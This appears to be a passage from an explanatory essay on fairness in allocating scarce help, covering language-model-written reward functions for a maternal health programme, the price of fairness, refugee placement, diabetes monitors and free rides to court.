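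*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes requests in ordinary language, such as putting low-income mothers first. Google's language model Gemini Pro receives the request and a list of the kinds of information the programme has about each mother, then writes several reward functions as computer code. The system simulates the calls each function would lead to and reports which age, income and education groups would benefit. Gemini Pro then picks the function that best fits the request and uses it as a starting point for the next attempt.

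A request that names two groups is harder, because the language model has to decide how to balance them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows that even "and" is ambiguous. A request to prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers could lead to a function that rewards listening only by mothers who are both. Listening by a young, low-income mother would then add nothing to the total, so the function would give no reason to call her. Another function might count each characteristic separately, so a mother with both would count double.

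They found that the Decision-Language Model made this choice unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one of the two groups, and sometimes chose a function even though another candidate was better for both. A request could also affect people it didn't mention. For example, putting low-income mothers first reduced listening among highly educated ones.

*Balancing Act* also includes an example of a different error. The request was to focus on young mothers, but the code used the wrong item from the numbered list of characteristics and rewarded listening only by mothers who had left school between the 6th and 9th grades.

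### Selecting a reward with a welfare function

Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, leaves the writing to the language model but gives the selection to a separate program:

1. Gemini Pro writes four reward functions in each of five rounds, for 20 candidates in all.
2. The program scores every candidate on each part of the request. It can do this by simulating the calls, or by asking the language model for a mark from 1 to 5.
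3. A welfare function that the user has chosen combines the scores, and the candidate with the highest result wins. The options are the sum, Nash welfare and the lowest score.

The health worker therefore makes the moral choice openly instead of leaving it to the language model. Moderate errors in the scores do limited damage. If each score is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its true value, the winner has at least 81% of the best candidate's welfare.

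The researchers simulated 2,100 ARMMAN mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They wrote 12 requests that each named two groups, such as mothers with low income and mothers of high age, and tried each on 15 versions of the programme. They measured how much listening changed in each named group compared with the ordinary reward, counting only the most extreme category, such as the lowest income bracket:

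| Selection method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulated scores, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulated scores, Nash welfare | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Simulated scores, lowest score | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Language model's marks, sum | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language model's marks, Nash welfare | −0.7% | −9.9% |
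| Language model's marks, lowest score | +8.2% | −1.6% |

With simulated scores, both groups benefited on average under all three welfare functions. The language model's own scores were much less reliable, and using them with Nash welfare gave worse results than the Decision-Language Model on both measures.

Surprisingly, selecting by the lowest simulated score gave no extra benefit to the group that did worse, and it cut the sum by almost half. This is probably because the program's scores came from reward functions that Gemini Pro had written for each half of the request, which may have defined "low income" differently from the researchers' final test. When the test counted the two most extreme categories, the group that did worse gained 0.3% under the lowest score and lost 1.2% under the sum. When it counted three categories, that group lost 2.0% under the lowest score and 4.4% under the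 sum.

With three categories, the two groups' changes added up to a loss under every method in the table. A health worker who thought of "low income" as the lowest three brackets would have asked for priority for two groups and, on average, left those groups worse off overall than if nobody had made a request.

The separate program was also better at avoiding side effects. Users can add a condition that listening should keep the same distribution across characteristics they haven't mentioned. The researchers measured the unwanted shift by how much listening moved between categories and how far. Adding the condition to the program's scoring reduced the shift from 0.316 to 0.099 and slightly raised the gain for the named groups, from 13.1% to 15.4%. Adding it to the Decision-Language Model's written instructions reduced the shift only from 0.302 to 0.276 and turned a 6.8% gain into a 0.3% loss.

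Adding a condition to keep total listening high had a similar effect. Total listening was then 3.9% lower than with the ordinary reward, instead of 5.4% lower, but the gain for the named groups fell to 8.9%.

This evidence comes entirely from simulation. The mothers' records were real, but the researchers simulated the effects of calls because ARMMAN had little data on those effects. They also wrote the requests from a template, so the test doesn't show whether the system would correctly interpret a health worker's own words.

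The welfare function protects only the parts of a request, so a mother who belongs to none of the named groups has no score of her own. Even in a named group, many mothers may never get a call, as in the simulation that gave priority to high-risk mothers.

### Noise and length bias

Some related work uses similar terms for different problems. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 to write reward functions for the same health programme, using comparisons judged by another language model. Their method is "robust" because it allows for errors in those comparisons and discourages the model from being confident when the judgements are almost evenly split.

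The researchers had a language model compare each method's results with those of the reward functions in the training data. When they reversed preferences in the data with a probability of 30%, the judge preferred their method's results to the reward functions' 63.9% of the time, against 45.0% for the ordinary method. Without the reversals, the ordinary method did better, by 55.0% to 35.3%. Neither method followed requests exactly. When asked to favour young and elderly women, both also gave extra weight to women with little education, and the ordinary method also gave extra weight to low income.

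This kind of robustness doesn't protect minorities. If 45% of people prefer one answer and 55% another, the data look much the same whether people are making random mistakes or two groups want different things. The method becomes more cautious in both cases, but it doesn't identify who disagrees or measure what they would lose.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward fairness" in a different sense, to mean removing biases from a reward model, such as a tendency to give higher rewards to long answers. It treats rewards as a resource to share out, and uses Jain's index and related measures to make the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers more even across the data. The resource is shared among comparisons between answers, grouped for instance by length or by whether they concern helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model could score perfectly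 on these measures and still give the top rank to the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant.

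## What protection costs

The 25% floor lowers the expected number of clinic patients taking their medicine from 2.4 a week to 2.3125. Researchers usually report such a loss as the price of fairness, the share of the best achievable total that a planner gives up by adding a protection:

price of fairness = (best total − total with the protection) / best total

For the clinic, this is 0.0875 / 2.4, or 3.6%. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced the measure and calculated how high it can go.

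### The worst case

Their planner divides resources among n people, each of whom could reach the same return if the planner served nobody else. If the planner maximises Nash welfare, which engineers also call proportional fairness, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

If the planner uses maximin, with ties broken as in leximin, it is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, later found the exact limit for Nash welfare, which is slightly lower for most group sizes. The formulas give these values:

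| People | Nash welfare, original limit | Nash welfare, exact limit | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

When two people are equally placed, fairness never reduces total utility by much. With thousands of people, the upper limits on this loss are so close to 100% that they barely help a planner estimate the likely loss.

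Bertsimas and colleagues show that a communications network can reach the maximin limit, and the same arithmetic applies to patients. Suppose three specialists have one day each. Three patients each need a different specialist, and two more need all three specialists at once. A full day of the right care is worth 1 to any of the five, and part of a day is worth proportionally less. A planner who maximises the sum treats only the first three patients, for a total of 3. Maximin gives all five a third of a day, for a total of 1.67, which is 44% below the maximum. Nash welfare gives 0.6 of a day to each of the first three and 0.2 to each of the others, for a total of 2.2, which is 27% below the maximum. The losses are large because a full day of care for either of the last two patients takes a day from all three specialists, who could have treated three people in that time.

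The limits on the loss in total return rise when some people could gain much more than others. In such cases, the original formula for maximin applies it to the share of their own best return that each person gets. If one of two people could reach ten times the return of the other, the formula limits the loss to 51%. Cao and colleagues prove that the limit is highest when one person could reach a very large return and everyone else a very small one.

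All these limits assume that the planner can mix options, for instance by holding a lottery. Without that assumption, the loss can approach 100% of total utility even with two people. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 to whoever gets all of it, but only 0.01 to each of two people who share it. A planner who insists on equal results has to split the treatment, which loses 98% of the total. A planner who protects only people's prospects can toss a coin instead, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5 and loses nothing on average.

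### Losses as a share of the gain

The 3.6% for the clinic's floor is low partly because of what it leaves in the denominator. Of the 2.4 patients who take their medicine under the best plan, 1.7 would have done so with no visits at all, and no rule about visits can put those at risk. The visits add 0.7. The floor reduces that gain to 0.6125, a loss of 12.5%. Other protections look different on the two measures as well:

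| Protection | Expected total | Share of total lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% floor on visits | 2.3125 | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Floor of 0.15 on outcomes | 2.30 | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Nash welfare, week by week | 2.20 | 8.3% | 28.6% |
| 50% floor on visits | 2.175 | 9.4% | 32.1% |

If the clinic added 100 patients who never miss a dose and need no visits, the loss caused by the floor would fall below 0.1% of the total, although nothing would have changed for A, B, C and D. The loss would still be 12.5% of the gain over giving no help. This second percentage is usually more informative, and ProbFair's results also count only that gain.

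A manager might prefer to know how many extra visits they would have to pay for to make up the loss. With the floor in place, each additional visit would go to B and add 0.30, so recovering 0.0875 would take about 0.29 more visits a week, or about 15 a year on top of the present 104.

### Placing refugees

Refugee resettlement has produced some of the most detailed evidence on this price. Agencies decide where in a country a refugee will live, and the location strongly affects whether they find work. Researchers have built systems that predict each person's chance of employment in each place and then maximise average employment. Versions are in use in Switzerland and the United States. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, asked what this does to particular groups, and begin with a small example. Two groups have 50 people each, and two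 locations have 50 places each. The chances of finding work are:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Everyone is more likely to find work in Location 1, but being placed there raises the probability by 0.2 for members of Group A and only 0.1 for members of Group B. Maximizing the sum therefore places all of Group A there, and 45 people from Group A and 5 from Group B are expected to find work. Reversing the placements changes those numbers to 35 and 10. This doubles Group B's expected employment but reduces the total from 50 to 45, or by 10%.

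Splitting each location evenly between the groups gives 40 and 7.5 jobs, a total of 47.5, which is 5% fewer than the optimised placement. The agency could expect the same total from placing people at random, so the even split loses all the jobs that the optimisation had added.

Freund and colleagues leave the choice of protection to the agency. Their method accepts any rule that sets an achievable floor for each group's average chance of employment, and they tested three:

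- **Random.** No group may do worse than it would under random placement.
- **Proportional.** Each group gets a share of every location's places in line with its size, and its floor is the best it could do with those places.
- **Maximin.** Every group has the same floor, set as high as possible.

Refugees arrive over the year, and the agency has to place each one before it knows who will come next. A standard method assigns each location a charge equal to what later arrivals stand to lose if someone takes a place there now. Each person goes wherever their chance of work minus the charge is highest. If Location 1 has a charge of 0.15 and Location 2 has none, someone from Group A scores 0.75 in Location 1 and 0.70 in Location 2, while someone from Group B scores 0.05 and 0.10. Group A therefore goes to Location 1 and Group B to Location 2, as they would under the summed objective.

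Freund and colleagues enforce the floors by multiplying each group's chances by 1 plus the shadow price of its floor, before subtracting the charge. With a multiplier of 3, Group B's gain from Location 1 counts as 0.3 instead of 0.1. The charge then has to rise, because more people want the same places. At a charge of 0.25, Group B scores 0.35 in Location 1 and 0.30 in Location 2, while Group A scores 0.65 and 0.70, so Group B now goes to Location 1 and Group A to Location 2.

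Multipliers work less well for small groups. They make a group's expected result meet its floor, but good and bad luck mostly cancel out only in a large group, such as one of several hundred people, and not in a group of one or two. The best location for late arrivals may also be full already, and one poor placement can determine a small group's average while hardly changing a large group's. In the American data, 12 of the 26 countries of origin had only a handful of cases.

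Freund and colleagues therefore designed a second method for small groups. Before each placement, it estimates whether the person's group is on course to meet its floor. If not, it sends the person to the location where their chance is highest, whatever the charge. It also reserves some places in every location for these cases and limits how many reserved places any one group can use.

They tested both methods on records from 2016. The American data came from one of the country's largest resettlement agencies and covered 1,175 cases and 27 locations. The Dutch data covered 1,543 cases and 35 locations, and the researchers grouped people once by age and once by education. Success meant finding work within 90 days in the United States and within two years in the Netherlands. The table gives the results under the maximin rule, as a percentage of what an unprotected planner could have achieved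 by knowing all the arrivals in advance:

| Method | Netherlands, by age | Netherlands, by education | United States, by country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Charges only, no protection | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Charges and multipliers | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Charges, multipliers and reserved places | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Best plan with floors and full foresight | 97% | 99% | 99% |

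Under the other two rules, the losses were the same or smaller. Across all the tests, the protected methods lost 1% to 5%, but the unprotected method also lost 1% or 2% because future arrivals are unknown. Protection accounts for at most 3 percentage points of the loss. That maximum occurred with the Dutch age groups, where protection removed about 6% of the unprotected method's gain over random placement.

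The groups furthest below their floors did much better with protection. Random placement and the unprotected method both left the worst-placed group with less than half of its floor in several tests. With multipliers, the worst-placed Dutch group reached at least 91% of its floor on average. In the American data, the version with reserved places achieved at least 92%. A refugee agency that promised to meet the floors would still have fallen somewhat short.

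Freund and colleagues give two reasons why protection lowered the total so little. Some floors were so easy to meet that the unprotected method met them anyway. In other cases, the groups stood to gain very similar amounts from each location. Suppose someone from one group has chances of 0.70 and 0.40 in two locations, and someone from another has 0.68 and 0.39. Swapping their places moves a benefit of about 0.3 from one to the other and lowers the total by only 0.01. In the example with Groups A and B, each swap lost half of the benefit it moved.

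These results depend on employment predictions, which the simulations treat as correct. Like other group floors, these floors protect only a group's average. Families have to stay together, but the methods assume each person belongs to one group and don't cover families whose members belong to different groups.

### Balancing groups in health programmes

The loss in total utility from protecting individuals varies more widely in the evidence from restless bandits. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a digital health programme with a limited supply of blood sugar monitors to send to people with diabetes. One group responds quickly to the monitors, another responds more slowly, and a third dislikes technology but improves without it. A planner who maximises total utility sends the monitors to the first group.

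Killian and colleagues object to guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of help, because some monitors would then go to the third group, which doesn't need them. The clinic's floor has the same problem. It lowers the total by 0.0875, and 0.0375 of that loss comes from visits to C, who is already likely to take the medicine. Killian and colleagues instead aim to balance the groups' outcomes, using either maximin or Nash welfare.

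The two can differ a great deal in price. In one of their examples, a planner has two units of help. The first group's return is 1 plus 2 for each unit it gets, and the second group's is 4 plus 4 for each unit:

| Objective | First group | Second group | Total | Share of total lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Nash welfare | 3 | 8 | 11 | 15% | 25% |
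| Maximin | 5 | 4 | 9 | 31% | 50% |

Nash welfare triples the first group's return. Maximin raises it further but removes all help from the second group, which ends up slightly behind.

For their main test, Killian and colleagues simulated 300 people with diabetes in six groups, divided by age and sex. They based the simulation on public data about how the disease progresses and how often people drop out of a prevention programme. Some policies cut the Gini index of inequality between the groups' outcomes by two-thirds while keeping 90% of the largest gain any policy achieved. The index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality, so the cut could be from 0.6 to 0.2 or only from 0.06 to 0.02.

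In a simulated maternal health programme, outcomes became two to four times more balanced, with a loss of up to 15%. The researchers also invented a population of 100 people in five groups, two of which barely respond to help. When the planner could help 20 people at a time, maximin and Nash welfare both made outcomes at least ten times more balanced with almost no loss. When the planner could help 33, the loss under maximin grew noticeably because the additional help went to the two groups that barely respond. Under Nash welfare, the planner passed over those groups and balanced outcomes among the other three.

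Nash welfare favored small groups, because the same amount of help raises a small group's total by a larger proportion. The first version of the method therefore gave too much to a group of five. Killian and colleagues corrected this by copying members of the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, allocating help among these equal groups, and then scaling the shares back down.

### What makes protection cheap or expensive

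How much a protection reduces the total gain depends mostly on how much people differ in what they gain. The clinic's floor moves visits from B, who gains 0.30 from each, to C and D, who gain 0.15 and 0.10. If C and D gained 0.29 each, the same floor would reduce the total gain by less than 1%. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* found that when people are identical, one policy can achieve both the highest sum and the fairest prospects. It extends this result to systems such as taxi platforms, where a company has an interest of its own. If the drivers are interchangeable, the company can share out the work at random, which is fair to them and doesn't reduce the total gain on average.

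Scarcity usually raises the price. The table shows the clinic's 25% floor with different numbers of visits a week:

| Visits a week | Largest possible gain | Gain with the floor | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.2375 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.6125 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8375 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

With one visit a week, the floor uses all of it, and the clinic has to assign it by lottery. With three visits, the floor moves only a quarter of a visit from C to D. Killian and colleagues' invented population is an exception to this pattern, because maximin could direct the extra help to where it was wasted.

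A stricter guarantee causes a larger loss, and the loss can grow faster than the guarantee. Doubling the clinic's floor from 25% to 50% raises the loss from 0.0875 to 0.225, because above one third the additional visits come from A, who benefits most. Transplant research suggests that the loss also depends on which protection is chosen. Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of American heart transplants by Hasankhani and Khademi in which Nash welfare caused a smaller loss than maximin. They also cite a 2014 finding by Dickerson and colleagues that fairness causes a small loss in the standard model of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

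Much of the encouraging evidence comes from studies that protected groups. Freund and colleagues protected between 7 and 26 groups in populations of more than a thousand cases, and Killian and colleagues protected six groups of patients with diabetes. A planner who only has to meet an average for each of a few groups can still choose the people who benefit most within each one. This limits the loss of total benefit but leaves the others in the group unprotected. ProbFair applied its floors to every individual and gave up 11% and 19% of the achievable benefit.

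Prediction errors tend to exaggerate how much protection reduces total benefit. A planner who picks the largest predicted benefits will tend to pick people whose benefits the model has overestimated, so the highest predicted total is partly the result of error. If a visit to B adds 0.20 instead of 0.30, the clinic's floor reduces total benefit by 0.0375 a week, less than half the reduction the clinic would have calculated.

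### Whether the total is the right yardstick

The price of fairness counts any fall in the total as a loss, but that choice of measure can't be justified by arithmetic alone. A planner who accepted a different welfare function could instead calculate what is lost by maximizing the sum. In the clinic, moving from the sum to Nash welfare lowers the total by 8.3%. But if the planner measures results by Nash welfare, converted into the same units as the patients' returns, maximizing the sum gives a result 5.4% lower than maximizing Nash welfare does. The lowest patient's chance is also half as high under the sum.

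Even someone who cares only about the total may be comparing a protected plan with an unprotected one that could never have gone ahead. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals for rescheduling American flights after bad weather to minimise the airlines' total cost of delay. Most of the proposals went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost by them, even though delays cost the airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Bertsimas and colleagues regard the price of fairness as practically unavoidable if a plan is to be ethically acceptable and practicable.

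Freund and colleagues warn that a refugee agency could run into legal trouble in the European Union if its system affects people from different countries very differently. Sjef van Grinsven, a director at the Dutch agency for asylum seekers, told them that fairness was "an absolute necessity" for an organisation working with vulnerable people. Users may also abandon a service that neglects them, and a calculation that assumes a fixed population omits that loss.

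An agency that wants to trade the total against fairness must decide how much of one to give up for the other. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose asking the people with a stake in the decision what they value, then finding the policy that best fits their answers. Their example is a programme of free rides to court. People who miss a court date may face arrest and weeks in jail, and some miss it because they have no way to get there.

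One study used records of 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. It assumed that a ride to court costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one appears. Ranking clients by predicted benefit per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. Under this ranking, with a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

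In their formula, a policy scores points for rides and court appearances and loses points for unequal spending:

score = value of rides and appearances − Σ λ × |spending per client in the group − average spending per client|

The sum runs over the groups, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to each group's gap. If one appearance is worth 1 point and λ for Vietnamese clients is 0.05, then, ignoring the other terms, the office would accept five fewer appearances per 100 clients to close a gap of one dollar. Someone who thinks five is too many or too few can argue for a different λ.

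The formula's effect also depends heavily on what people ask to have equalised. Equal spending would still buy fewer rides for Vietnamese clients, because their rides are longer. The office could narrow the gap by spending less on everyone else, which is a form of levelling down. The points for rides discourage that but don't rule it out.

A floor also implies a rate of exchange, though nobody has to state it. The clinic's floor acts like a weight of 3 on D, so the clinic in effect gives up three weeks of B's medicine for one week of D's. If D's predicted benefit falls to 0.02, it gives up fifteen. A committee that readily agreed to "a 25% chance for everyone" might balk at fifteen to one, so it should see both figures before it decides.

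Deciding who should sit on that committee is harder. Under Freund and colleagues' approach, the agency or a policymaker defines the groups and chooses the fairness rule, engineers build a system that follows it, and caseworkers make the final placements. The engineers don't make the moral choice, but refugees have no say in it either. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues refer to stakeholders, who might include defendants or only the officials who pay for the rides. Patients like B and D would probably choose different rates, and neither is impartial. Narayanan and colleagues wanted a democratic debate before a health service adopted a utilitarian objective for donor livers. The case for debate is just as strong when the service has to decide how much of the total to give up.

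Some protections are meant to hold no matter how much total benefit they prevent. US law bars health programmes from valuing disabled patients' years of life at less than other patients', and the ban would apply even if an economist calculated that lifting it would add many years of life overall.
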